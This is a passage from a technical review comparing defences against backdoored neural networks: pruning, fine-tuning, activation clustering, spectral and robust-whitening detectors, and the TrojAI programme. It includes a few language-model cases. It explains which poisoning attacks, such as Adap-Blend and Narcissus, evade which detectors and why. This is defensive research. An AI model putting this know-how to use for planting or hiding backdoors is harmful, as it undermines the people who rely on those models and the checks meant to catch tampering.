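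The method also assumes a single target class, and Iwahana and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work. On CIFAR-10, their rule flags a class only if its shift is more than two standard deviations below the mean. If two of the ten classes had equally small shifts and the other eight had equal larger ones, both small shifts would be exactly two standard deviations below the mean, and the rule would flag neither class.

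## Four pruning methods tested against the same twelve attacks

Fine-pruning, ANP, CLP and RNP each did well in the papers that introduced them, but those papers used different attacks, networks and settings, so comparing their results doesn't show which pruning criterion generalises best. Xu and Koffas, whose group built the Grond attack, ran all four methods on the same backdoored networks. Fine-pruning selects neurons with low activity on clean images, ANP selects the neurons most sensitive to weight changes, and CLP selects channels with a high Lipschitz constant. RNP selects the filters that shrink when a network relearns a task it has unlearned.

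### The test

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each of twelve attacks and poisoned 5% of the training data by default. Nine of the attacks are familiar: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, the input-aware attack, Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, Narcissus, Adap-Blend, DFST and DFBA. The other three are AdvDoor, whose trigger is a faint pattern computed to fool a network; Bpp, which slightly reduces the number of colours in an image; and SSDT, which gives each image its own trigger and works only on images from classes the attacker has chosen. Blended mixed in random noise instead of the usual Hello Kitty picture.

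ANP and RNP used 1% of the training set as clean data, fine-pruning used 5%, and CLP used none. Xu and Koffas left every defence at its default settings instead of tuning it to the attack. A real defender would be in much the same position, because tuning requires the trigger.

### Each method fails on different attacks

These are the attack success rates after each defence, in per cent, for five of the attacks. The last row averages all twelve.

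| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00 | 71.71 | 1.06 | 49.02 | 13.82 |
| Blended | 100.00 | 99.99 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 57.98 |
| WaNet | 99.37 | 4.60 | 0.49 | 2.12 | 3.17 |
| Narcissus | 99.64 | 96.54 | 49.18 | 97.82 | 94.59 |
| Adap-Blend | 99.67 | 95.50 | 67.73 | 99.62 | 1.56 |
| Average of twelve | 98.8 | 56.3 | 15.8 | 22.7 | 22.7 |

CLP and RNP did equally well on average but failed on different attacks. CLP removed Blended almost completely but had no effect on Adap-Blend. RNP nearly eliminated Adap-Blend, but Blended still worked more than half the time. Each of the four methods did best on at least one attack. Even fine-pruning, which had by far the worst average, did best against DFBA, cutting its success rate to 0.03%.

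At least one of the four methods brought the success rate below 10% for every attack except Narcissus, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which method to use. Running several in turn would lower accuracy, sometimes by a lot. RNP worked against Adap-Blend but lowered clean accuracy from 92.74% to 78.63%, and on BadNets it lowered clean accuracy by 9 points.

The type of attack doesn't reliably predict which method will work. CLP left Narcissus with a success rate of 97.82% but cut the attack by Turner and colleagues to 0.38%, though both are clean-label attacks. Attacks with faint triggers were not harder to remove. All four methods cut WaNet and Bpp below 20%, whereas BadNets, which uses a visible patch, often survived fine-pruning and CLP. Xu and Koffas conjecture that attacks that barely change the pixels need stronger features inside the network, which makes them easier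 to find there.

### Pruning with the real trigger

Pruning by TAC, which requires the real trigger, was more reliable. It removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high for all ten published attacks on which Xu and Koffas tried it. Fine-pruning, ANP, CLP and RNP each left at least three of the twelve attacks with success rates above 10%, so each failed on at least one attack that TAC pruning removed. The backdoors in these attacks all depended on a small set of neurons, which none of the four trigger-free criteria reliably found.

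The comparison favours TAC, however, because Xu and Koffas could look at the attack success rate when choosing its threshold. A trigger-free method might rank the right neurons highest and still fail because its default threshold prunes too few.

The change in clean accuracy gives some indication of whether a method stopped too early or ranked the channels badly. Against Adap-Blend and Narcissus, CLP lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point, so it may have stopped too early. Against BadNets, it lowered clean accuracy by 4 points and still left the attack working half the time. It had evidently pruned channels that clean images need before removing all those the backdoor relies on, which points to a bad ranking. Similarly, ANP lowered clean accuracy by 6 points against Adap-Blend and left attack success at 67.73%.

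Cheng and Shen tested this in *UNIT* (2024) by varying RNP's threshold on a network with the Refool backdoor, and found that clean accuracy and attack success fell together. They conclude that some neurons in that network serve both the clean task and the backdoor, in which case no threshold would have made RNP work on it.

Xu and Koffas plot TAC only for 512 neurons in the last stage of the network, and the backdoor may be less concentrated in the earlier layers, which detect the trigger. Grond, an attack they designed with criteria like TAC in mind, removed the concentration, so backdoors need not be concentrated this way.

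### Other datasets and another architecture

Xu and Koffas repeated part of the test on German traffic signs and on ImageNet200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes. CLP was the only pruning method they included. These are the attack success rates after CLP pruning, in per cent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 49.02 | 0.47 | 64.86 |
| Blended | 0.54 | 0.00 | 23.38 |
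| WaNet | 2.12 | 18.14 | 99.78 |
| Input-aware | 0.74 | 14.63 | 84.49 |
| AdvDoor | 6.13 | 66.39 | 100.00 |
| Bpp | 1.89 | 2.29 | 2.34 |
| Narcissus | 97.82 | 97.60 | 86.37 |
| SSDT | 1.20 | 19.31 | 94.00 |

The CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks are both ResNet-18s, but the attacks rank differently on them. BadNets goes from one of CLP's worst results on CIFAR-10 to one of its best on traffic signs, while AdvDoor becomes ten times as successful. Only Bpp and Narcissus give roughly the same result on all three datasets.

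CLP does much worse on ImageNet200, but those networks also used a different optimiser, trained for half as long and had a newer architecture with large filters, InceptionNeXt. The number of classes is unlikely to be the main cause, because Zheng and colleagues used CLP to cut WaNet's success rate to 1.57% in a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, which also has 200 classes. They also found that the best threshold for CLP depends on the architecture, and Xu and Koffas kept the default. CLP may therefore have failed because of the threshold, its ranking of channels, or both.

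### Whether fine-tuning did better

Xu and Koffas also tested five defences that fine-tune the network without pruning it, and describe these as generally more effective. Their figures only partly support this, since the average attack success rate across the twelve attacks was 29.0% after the five fine-tuning methods and 29.4% after the four pruning methods.

Most of fine-tuning's advantage over pruning comes from one method, FT-SAM, which trains the network towards weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. It left an average attack success rate of 5.4%, and its worst result was 23.98%, on Narcissus. The other four fine-tuning methods averaged 35%, well above ANP, CLP and RNP. Fine-tuning was still clearly better on the two attacks that pruning handled worst, averaging 64% on Narcissus, compared with 85% for pruning, and 33% on Adap-Blend, compared with 66%.

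Xu and Koffas suggest that fine-tuning did better because it can update every neuron, while pruning changes only a few. If so, a defender who fine-tunes doesn't have to identify the backdoor neurons. But ordinary fine-tuning can also update every neuron, and it left an average of 43%.

Their other explanation fits FT-SAM better. They argue that most attacks create neurons with unusually large weights, and that FT-SAM corrects these outliers. When they measured how far each neuron's weights moved under FT-SAM, a few neurons' weights moved much more than the rest in all ten attacks they plotted. FT-SAM may therefore exploit the same concentration as pruning, with the advantage that it needs no cut-off for deciding which neurons to remove. Its success also depends on the setting, since on ImageNet200 it left AdvDoor at 98.90%, Narcissus at 83.37% and SSDT at 76%.

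### Two very different results for BadNets

Zheng and colleagues reported that CLP cut the success rate of BadNets to 1.38%, but in the later test it was 49.02%. Both groups used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a 3×3 patch as the trigger.

The poisoning rate explains little of the gap. Zheng and colleagues also tested CLP with 5% poisoning, the rate Xu and Koffas used, and it left 6.42%. (Their results by poisoning rate contain a probable error. They give 10% as their default, but the default results appear in the row for 1%. The text also says that the clean-label attack did best against CLP at 1% poisoning, while the table puts that result at 10%. They seem to have swapped the two labels, which doesn't affect the 5% row.)

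The training schedules differ more. Zheng and colleagues made 150 passes through the data, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and lowering it gradually. Xu and Koffas made 200 passes, started at 0.01 and lowered the rate in two steps. They also kept whichever version of the network did best on 1,000 validation images. The schedule is a plausible cause because the learning rate affects how large the weights become, and CLP's score measures the size of a channel's weights. Confirming this would require changing only the schedule.

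Cheng and Shen provide a third set of results, at a 10% poisoning rate. CLP reduced the attack success rate of BadNets to 1.18% and RNP reduced it to 0.64%, close to the results in the original papers. But Narcissus still succeeded 84.64% of the time after CLP and 79.96% after RNP, which agrees with Xu and Koffas. The failure on Narcissus therefore looks like a limit of both pruning criteria, while the earlier failure on BadNets may depend on how the network was trained.

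Cheng and Shen also found that the effect of the poisoning rate depends on the attack. When they lowered the rate from 1% to 0.1%, ANP's result on BadNets worsened from 7.56% to 37.27%. ANP's result on Blended was below 0.5% at both rates.

Some of these differences may be chance. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the group that built Grond, tested ANP on Blended with the same architecture, dataset, poisoning rate and description of the trigger. It also used ANP's default settings. The attack still succeeded 97.24% of the time in that test, but 0.33% of the time in the group's 2025 test. Neither comparison gives a measure of spread. A single entry in a table like the one above is therefore weak evidence about an attack. The broad finding that the methods fail on different attacks is more reliable than any particular failure.

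### Why a simple patch can be hard to detect

*BAN* also suggests why BadNets might be harder than it looks. It compares Neural Cleanse, which searches for a suspicious patch of pixels, with newer detectors that search for signs of a trigger in the network's internal features. The table shows how many of 20 ResNet-18 networks each detector flagged. "BTI-DBF, corrected" is a version repaired in *BAN*.

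| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | Unicorn | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean networks) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| BadNets | 20 | 14 | 18 | 5 | 18 |
| Blended | 20 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 20 |
| WaNet | 11 | 15 | 20 | 7 | 18 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 15 | 11 | 19 | 20 |

Neural Cleanse finds every BadNets network and none of the input-aware ones, while the original BTI-DBF does nearly the reverse. Xu and colleagues say the newer detectors do poorly on BadNets because its features are less prominent than those of later attacks.

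To measure prominence, they split the features in the layer before the final classification into two groups. Let $g(x)$ be the features of a clean image $x$ with label $y$, $f_L$ the final layer, $L$ the loss, and $m$ a mask with values between 0 and 1. They solve

$$\min_m\; L\big(f_L(g(x)\odot m),\,y\big) - L\big(f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big) + \lambda|m|.$$

The first term makes the kept features, $g(x)\odot m$, sufficient for the right answer. The second makes the remaining features give wrong answers, so features that push towards the attacker's class should end up among them. The last term keeps the mask small. They then measured the loss from the remaining features alone, which is high if those features strongly mislead the network. Across four attacks, with four networks each, this loss was much lower for BadNets than for the others. A detector that favours strong, easily separated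 features may therefore miss BadNets.

This can't fully explain BTI-DBF's failures, though, because most of those on BadNets and Blended came from a design fault. The original version lacks the penalty $\lambda|m|$, so its mask can grow until it keeps every feature and leaves none in the other group. Adding the penalty raised the number of networks it flagged from 5 to 18 for BadNets and from 0 to 20 for Blended.

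The networks in *BAN* were trained on nearly the same schedule as those in the 2025 test, so weak features could also help explain why CLP did badly on BadNets in that test. These results suggest that whether BadNets is the easy case depends on the defence and the training, although researchers often assume it is when they develop a criterion on BadNets and then test it on more elaborate attacks.

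### Rankings in other benchmarks

The same kind of reversal appears in older and larger comparisons. *TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) averaged results over ten networks for each attack. Fine-pruning lowered the success rate of BadNets by 82.9 points, from 93.3%, but lowered the rates of two stronger attacks by only about 27 points, from 100%. These were Latent Backdoor, which trains the backdoor into the network's internal representations, and IMC, which optimises the trigger and the network together. Pang and colleagues explain that both attacks involve all the neurons rather than a selected few, which makes them immune to pruning.

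Another of their measurements complicates this explanation. They took the most active neurons in the second-to-last layer for clean inputs, $N_c$, and for triggered inputs, $N_t$, and computed how little the two sets overlap:

$$\mathrm{NSR} = 1 - \frac{|N_t\cap N_c|}{|N_t\cup N_c|}.$$

This was 0.03 in a clean network and between 0.54 and 0.65 in networks with six different backdoors. Latent Backdoor scored 0.61 and IMC 0.64, compared with 0.59 for BadNets. Clean and triggered inputs therefore used different neurons to about the same extent in all six, but fine-pruning worked well on only some of them. As with TAC, a pattern measured using the trigger held across attacks, but a defence that had to work without the trigger did not.

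IMC was also the easiest attack to detect with STRIP, a different kind of defence. STRIP mixes an incoming image with clean ones and flags it if the network's prediction hardly changes. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 99% of IMC's triggered images but only 7% of those from BadNets.

Wu and colleagues built *BackdoorBench* because they thought such comparisons were too rare. They argue that other researchers quickly break methods based on an observation, and that most papers test too few attacks, models and datasets to show whether the observation generalises. Their benchmark has 20 attacks, 32 defences, five poisoning rates, four architectures and four datasets. Its 11,492 results cover about a fifth of the possible combinations.

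Some attacks seem to be hard for nearly every defence to remove. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) identifies Blended, SSBA, LF and SIG as difficult for both pruning and fine-tuning methods. It also finds ANP less consistent across architectures than the method it proposes. These findings partly conflict with the results above, where ANP and CLP removed Blended almost completely.

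Comparisons outside image classification are smaller. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compares ways of choosing what to prune in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. HiddenKiller, an attack whose trigger is a sentence structure, still succeeded 31.7% of the time after gradient-based pruning and 37.4% after Bayesian pruning. The Bayesian method did slightly better against StyleBkd, whose trigger is a writing style, with a success rate of 29.5% compared with 30.3% for the gradient-based method, but that difference is within the margin of error.

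*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested fine-pruning on object detectors at thresholds from 10% to 90% and found none that gave an acceptable trade-off on any detector. Attack success fell below 50% on three detectors only after severe damage to their normal performance. Against attacks that make objects disappear, more pruning made the attack more successful, presumably because a damaged detector misses more objects anyway.

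A ranking can also change when the attacks stay the same. *TARE* (2026) compares five defences on thirteen backdoors. It uses networks that were never poisoned to separate backdoor removal from a defence's other effects. Under two scoring conventions, ranking the defences by removal instead of by the usual published score swaps one neighbouring pair. Under a third, four of the ten pairs change order and one defence, NAD, drops from second place to last. The conventions differ only in how they treat a single backdoor that NAD failed to remove. The order means little in the main version of the ranking, because the removal scores of all five defences lie within 0.003 of one another.

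## Poisoned training samples that form a separate cluster

A defender who has the training data can remove the poisoned samples and retrain the network instead of pruning it. To find them, the defender passes every training image through the network and records all its activations in a late layer, which together form the image's representation. In the attacker's target class, poisoned and clean images often have such different representations that they form two clusters. The difference can lie in a combination of many neurons, so the clusters may exist even when no single neuron has an unusual distribution.

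### Splitting each class in two

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a backdoored network gives a real speed-limit sign and a triggered stop sign the same label for different reasons. The network also still has to tell ordinary stop signs from speed-limit signs, so a poisoned stop sign should keep much of the representation of a stop sign. Their method has four steps:

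1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record the last hidden layer's activations for every training sample.
2. Group the samples by label and compress each representation to ten numbers.
3. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which looks for the split that puts samples closest to the centre of their own cluster, measured by squared distance.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

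The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify that cluster. If the new network assigns most of the samples to another class, their labels were probably false. This test should fail on clean-label attacks, whose poisoned images belong to the class on their label. Another test, which takes less compute, compares the sizes of the two clusters. Poisoned classes split into a large and a small cluster, while the larger cluster in a clean class holds at most 70% of the samples.

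With 10% of the data in each class poisoned, the clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of handwritten digits into poisoned and clean, compared with 58.6% when applied to the raw pixels. It also made no errors on film reviews with a trigger phrase at the end, and still worked when the digits 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one class. The researchers saw no obvious way for an attacker to get around it, but they never tested it with less than 10% of a target class poisoned.

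### The direction of greatest variation

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, published a second method in the same month. For each class, it subtracts the average representation $\hat R$ from every sample's representation $R(x_i)$ and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's top right singular vector, $v$, is the direction in which the class varies most. Each sample's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

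$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender needs an upper limit on the number of samples the attacker could have poisoned. The defender then removes 1.5 times that many samples from each class, starting with the highest-scoring, and retrains.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the clusters are far enough apart. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned, with $\varepsilon$ below one half, and that neither the clean nor the poisoned samples have a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If their means $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ satisfy

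$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|_2^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then some threshold along $v$ has less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples above it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones below it. Halving the amount of poison doubles the squared distance required.

The reason is visible in the covariance of the whole class, which records its variance in every direction. With $\Delta = \mu_D-\mu_W$, it is

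$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top,$$

where $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ are the covariances of the clean and poisoned samples. The last term adds variance along the line between the two clusters. If it adds enough, that line becomes the direction of greatest variation.

In a two-dimensional example, the representations of clean and poisoned images each have a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the poisoned cluster is centred 8 units above the clean one. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the images is poisoned, the poison adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\times 64$ to the overall vertical variance.

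| Poisoned share of the class | Horizontal variance | Vertical variance | Direction of greatest variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 6.76 | vertical |
| 5% | 4 | 4.04 | vertical, barely |
| 1% | 4 | 1.63 | horizontal |

At 1%, the method ranks images by their horizontal position, which is unrelated to the trigger. The clusters are still eight standard deviations apart vertically, so a defender who knew to use the vertical position could separate them almost perfectly.

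Activation clustering has the same weakness. If the clusters are Gaussian, cutting the clean one in half horizontally reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centre by $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\times 4$, or about 2.5. Splitting off the poison reduces it by 3.04 when 5% of the samples are poisoned but only 0.63 when 1% are, so at 1% k-means would cut the clean images in half.

The example never meets the proven condition, which would require a squared distance of 240 at 10%, but the spectral method still picks the right direction at 10%. The method also seems to work on real networks that don't meet the condition. Tran and colleagues' statistics for two networks imply squared distances of roughly a quarter of what the theorem requires in one and half in the other. In 16 main tests on CIFAR-10, with a single pixel or a small X or L as the trigger, the attack's success rate after retraining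 was within one percentage point of a clean network's. In one of these tests, 57 of 250 poisoned images survived the filter, too few to recreate the backdoor.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) described the spectral signature as a property of all known backdoor attacks, but tested it only on small marks added to mislabelled images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images are correctly labelled. For most pairs of classes, detection based on the spectral signature found none of the poisoned images, even though the defender knew which class to search.

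### Weak signals and SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the horizontal-direction problem was common in practice. To solve it, they rescale the representations until clean images vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening. Any remaining direction of high variance should then come from the poison. In the two-dimensional example, whitening halves the horizontal distances. At a 1% share, the variance is then 1 in the horizontal direction and 1.63 in the vertical direction, so the vertical direction now has the higher variance.

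The defender doesn't know which images are clean. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class would also remove the extra variance from the poison, leaving a variance of exactly 1 in every direction. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator of the covariance, which a small share of corrupted samples cannot shift far. Robust estimation needs many samples. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 images per class, and each image's representation has 4,096 numbers, so SPECTRE first projects the representations onto fewer directions.

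It then scores each whitened representation $\tilde h_i$ by

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\,\tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2-1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance after whitening. With $\alpha=0$ all directions count equally, and with a very large $\alpha$ only the top one counts. Hayase and colleagues set it to 4, because each extreme missed many poisoned images in some of their tests. To find the target class, SPECTRE repeats the procedure for every class and picks the one with the highest average score.

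These are the attack success rates they measured after retraining, in per cent.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.1 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 0.0 |
| Wave pattern | 500 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 98.7 | 0.4 |
| Wave pattern | 125 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 88.9 | 0.0 |

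With 125 poisoned images, the spectral method made the one-pixel attack more successful because it removed clean images, which increased the share of poisoned ones. In the same setting, SPECTRE found 124 of the 125 poisoned images. It found only 51 when ordinary whitening replaced its robust whitening, and none without whitening, so robust whitening accounts for much of its advantage.

SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in tests of Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. In one version of the attack with 125 poisoned images, the spectral method found one and clustering found 17. Poisoned images can therefore form a separate cluster even when their labels are correct, although the signal may be too weak for the older methods to detect.

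### Attacks without a clear cluster

Qi and colleagues plotted the representations for nine published attacks and saw two clusters in every case. They then tested four defences on six of these attacks and on two of their own, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, designed to avoid this separation. One of the six, TaCT, works only on images from a chosen class. The fourth defence, SCAn, models how images vary within a class and tests whether a class is better described as two groups.

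Each attack used 150 mislabelled or altered images in the target class, about 3% of that class. The table gives the percentage of these images that each defence removed, averaged over three runs. The last column shows the silhouette score, which is higher when the poisoned and clean images lie further apart relative to their spread.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Silhouette score |
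|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 0.47 |
| Blended | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 0.26 |
| SSBA | 63.5 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 0.39 |
| Input-aware | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 | 0.44 |
| Clean-label | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 0.40 |
| TaCT | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.29 |
| Adap-Blend | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 0.11 |
| Adap-Patch | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.09 |

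After SPECTRE and retraining, Adap-Blend still succeeded 69.0% of the time and Adap-Patch 94.8%. Adap-Blend's resistance to the defence came with a lower success rate when no defence was used, at 76.5% compared with 89.0% for Blended.

Activation clustering failed on most of the published attacks too, even though their poisoned samples formed separate clusters. The main reason seems to be that there were too few poisoned samples. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number to 300 images, the share of poisoned samples that clustering removed rose from 0% to 85.3% for Blended and from 30.6% to 95.7% for the input-aware attack, much as we would expect from the two-dimensional example, but it stayed at 0% for SSBA.

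SPECTRE was less consistent on other datasets. On German traffic signs, it removed all the poison from BadNets but none from Blended, TaCT or the input-aware attack. The older spectral method removed between 71% and 98% of the poison from those three, but also removed 17.8% of the clean images. SPECTRE removes images from only one class, so it probably chose the wrong class and missed clusters that did exist.

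The same explanation might account for some of its failures on Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. When Qi and colleagues used the true labels to find the flat boundary that best separates poisoned from clean representations, their attacks still left some separation, though much less than ordinary attacks do. Both attacks became easier to detect when they used 1,000 poisoned images. Qi and colleagues left open whether an attacker who only poisons data could remove the separation completely.

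### Defences that create the separation

If ordinary training doesn't separate poisoned samples from clean ones enough, a defender who controls training can try to force them apart. Confusion training, a method from Qi and several of the same co-authors, adds clean images with random labels to the training data. The random labels stop the network from learning ordinary features, but it can still learn the trigger. Samples whose labels it still predicts correctly are then suspicious.

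Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, use opposing objectives instead. They give the defender 1,000 clean images, $B$, and train a detector $f_\theta$ on these and the suspect training data, $D$:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x)\big) - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x)\big).$$

For unlabelled data, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the variance of the network's scores for the different classes. The first term lowers the loss on clean images, and the second raises it on the whole training set. The two effects roughly cancel on clean images, but only the second affects poisoned images, so their loss ends up high.

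When very few images are poisoned, the second term acts almost entirely on clean images and the method stops working. ASSET therefore adds an inner loop that trains a small network to pick out the most suspicious images in each batch. It then increases the loss only on those images. The inner loop uses the backdoored network's representations, so ASSET still depends partly on the separation that ordinary training produces.

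Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven other detectors in 56 settings. Only ASSET detected the strongest clean-label attack. They explain that the attack's trigger is closely entangled with the ordinary features of the target class, so confusion training disrupts the trigger along with those features.

The older detectors did even worse in self-supervised learning. The network first trains on unlabelled images, so the defender can't compare images within a class. Each older detector that Pan and colleagues could adapt to this setting found less than 26% of the poisoned images on average. Detectors that use representations also got much worse when the victim fine-tuned an existing network, because fine-tuning separated the poisoned images from the clean ones less than training from scratch did. ASSET's average detection rate was 69.3% higher than the best alternative's in self-supervised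 learning and 33.2% higher in fine-tuning.

Pan and colleagues argue that perfect detection must be possible in principle, because poisoned images don't occur naturally and so their distribution doesn't overlap with that of clean images. It follows that a detector exists, but not that a network's representations contain the information the detector would need.

### Removing ordinary variation

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, return to ordinary training and try to subtract the variation that clean images explain. For each training image, SCR takes the representation $h_i$ and looks for the closest mixture of clean reference images with the same label, whose representations are $h_j^r$:

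$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|h_i-\sum_j\alpha_j h_j^r\Big\|_2^2+\lambda\|\alpha\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha_j\ge 0,\ \ \sum_j\alpha_j=1.$$

The constant $\lambda$ discourages mixtures that rely on only a few references. The residual is what remains after subtracting the mixture. A large residual alone is weak evidence of poisoning, because an unusual clean image would have one too. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many residuals in a class share, checks whether it is much larger than the shifts in other classes, and flags the images that lie furthest along it.

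They tested nine detectors against up to twelve attacks, mostly with 0.1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and provided 30 clean images per class to the detectors that needed them. Beatrix, one of the nine, looks for unusual relationships between activations. Another version first amplifies the activations related to the backdoor by training the network with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which FT-SAM uses for fine-tuning. These are the average percentages of poisoned images that six of the detectors found.

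| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 40.0 | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| Beatrix | 81.2 | 37.4 | 53.7 |
| Beatrix with SAM | 83.2 | 68.8 | 77.8 |
| Confusion training | 80.3 | 62.0 | 87.0 |
| SPECTRE | 86.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 |
| SCR | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

Amplifying the separation with SAM improved detection on average, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced Beatrix's detection rate for Blended from 96.2% to 72.8%. Confusion training was even less consistent, finding none of Adap-Blend's poisoned images on CIFAR-10 but 98.6% of them on CIFAR-100.

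SCR found at least 98% of the poison in every test, including those with Adap-Blend, and on average flagged less than 2% of the clean images. Tailoring the mixture to each image mattered a lot, since detection on Tiny-ImageNet fell to 44.4% when Yang and colleagues subtracted the average of the clean references instead. These results come from the people who proposed the method, and SPECTRE had also removed nearly all the poison in its original tests. SCR also assumes a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, every class might have a large shift, and none would stand out.

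When Yang and colleagues specified which class was poisoned and how many images to look for, SPECTRE found 83.4% of Adap-Blend's poisoned images on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.9% in the earlier test. This supports the idea that SPECTRE had previously searched the wrong class, but the researchers also used over three times as much poison, which makes Adap-Blend easier to detect.

On CIFAR-100, SPECTRE found only 17.2% of the poisoned images, probably because they were no longer a minority in the target class. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, so poisoning 1% of the whole dataset adds about 500 images to the target class, and half of the class is then poisoned. SPECTRE flagged roughly 500 images, so random guessing would have found about half of the poison. SPECTRE found far less, which suggests that its scores separated the two groups but treated the clean images as the outliers. Methods that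 look for a small cluster therefore depend on the poisoning rate within the target class, which can be very high even when the rate for the whole dataset is low.

The evidence on clean-label attacks is also mixed. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* warns that clean-label poison close to legitimate data defeats simple spectral filters. But SPECTRE, with the same help, found at least 97% of the poison for three of the four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. The exception was COMBAT, which poisoned half of the target class. A newer clean-label attack, in *Checkerboard* (2026), is more consistent with that warning. Its poisoned images largely overlap with clean ones on CIFAR-10. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they occupy somewhat different regions but still don't form a second group that Beatrix can detect.

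A spectral method can also fail when learning the ordinary task collapses the network's representations into tight groups, one for each answer. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studied backdoors in language models that reason with internal vectors instead of written words. The chance that a triggered input scored higher than a clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, was 0.992 partway through training but fell to 0.587 after this collapse. By then, the top singular vector pointed along the difference between the two ordinary answers, which corresponds to the horizontal axis in the two-dimensional example.

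## Weight statistics in the US government's TrojAI programme

Each defence discussed so far looks for a pattern that researchers first noticed in a few backdoored networks. A defender can instead collect many networks, some clean and some backdoored, and train a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their weights. The classifier may find patterns that nobody had noticed, but it learns them from one collection of networks and may not work on others.

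The largest test of this approach was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's findings from 2020 until it ended. TrojAI assumed that an organisation receives a finished model from an outside supplier and has to decide whether to trust it. Its test staff built 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned, for tasks from image classification to malware detection. The largest model had nine billion parameters.

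### How the rounds worked

In each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a set of labelled models for training and kept a test set hidden on its own machines. Teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran on those machines without internet access. NIST also held back a third set to check whether teams were tuning their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

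A detector gives each model $i$ a probability $p_i$ that it is trojaned. The early rounds scored these probabilities by cross-entropy,

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one. Answering 0.5 every time gives 0.69, and the target was about half that. Confident mistakes are expensive, since a probability of 0.999 for a clean model costs 6.9 while 0.9 costs only 2.3. Teams therefore spent a lot of effort adjusting their probabilities. In a round on PDF malware, the submission with the lowest cross-entropy, 0.147, used only two values, 0 and 0.92. Another submission separated the clean models from the trojaned ones better but had a cross-entropy of 0.244.

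TrojAI later switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

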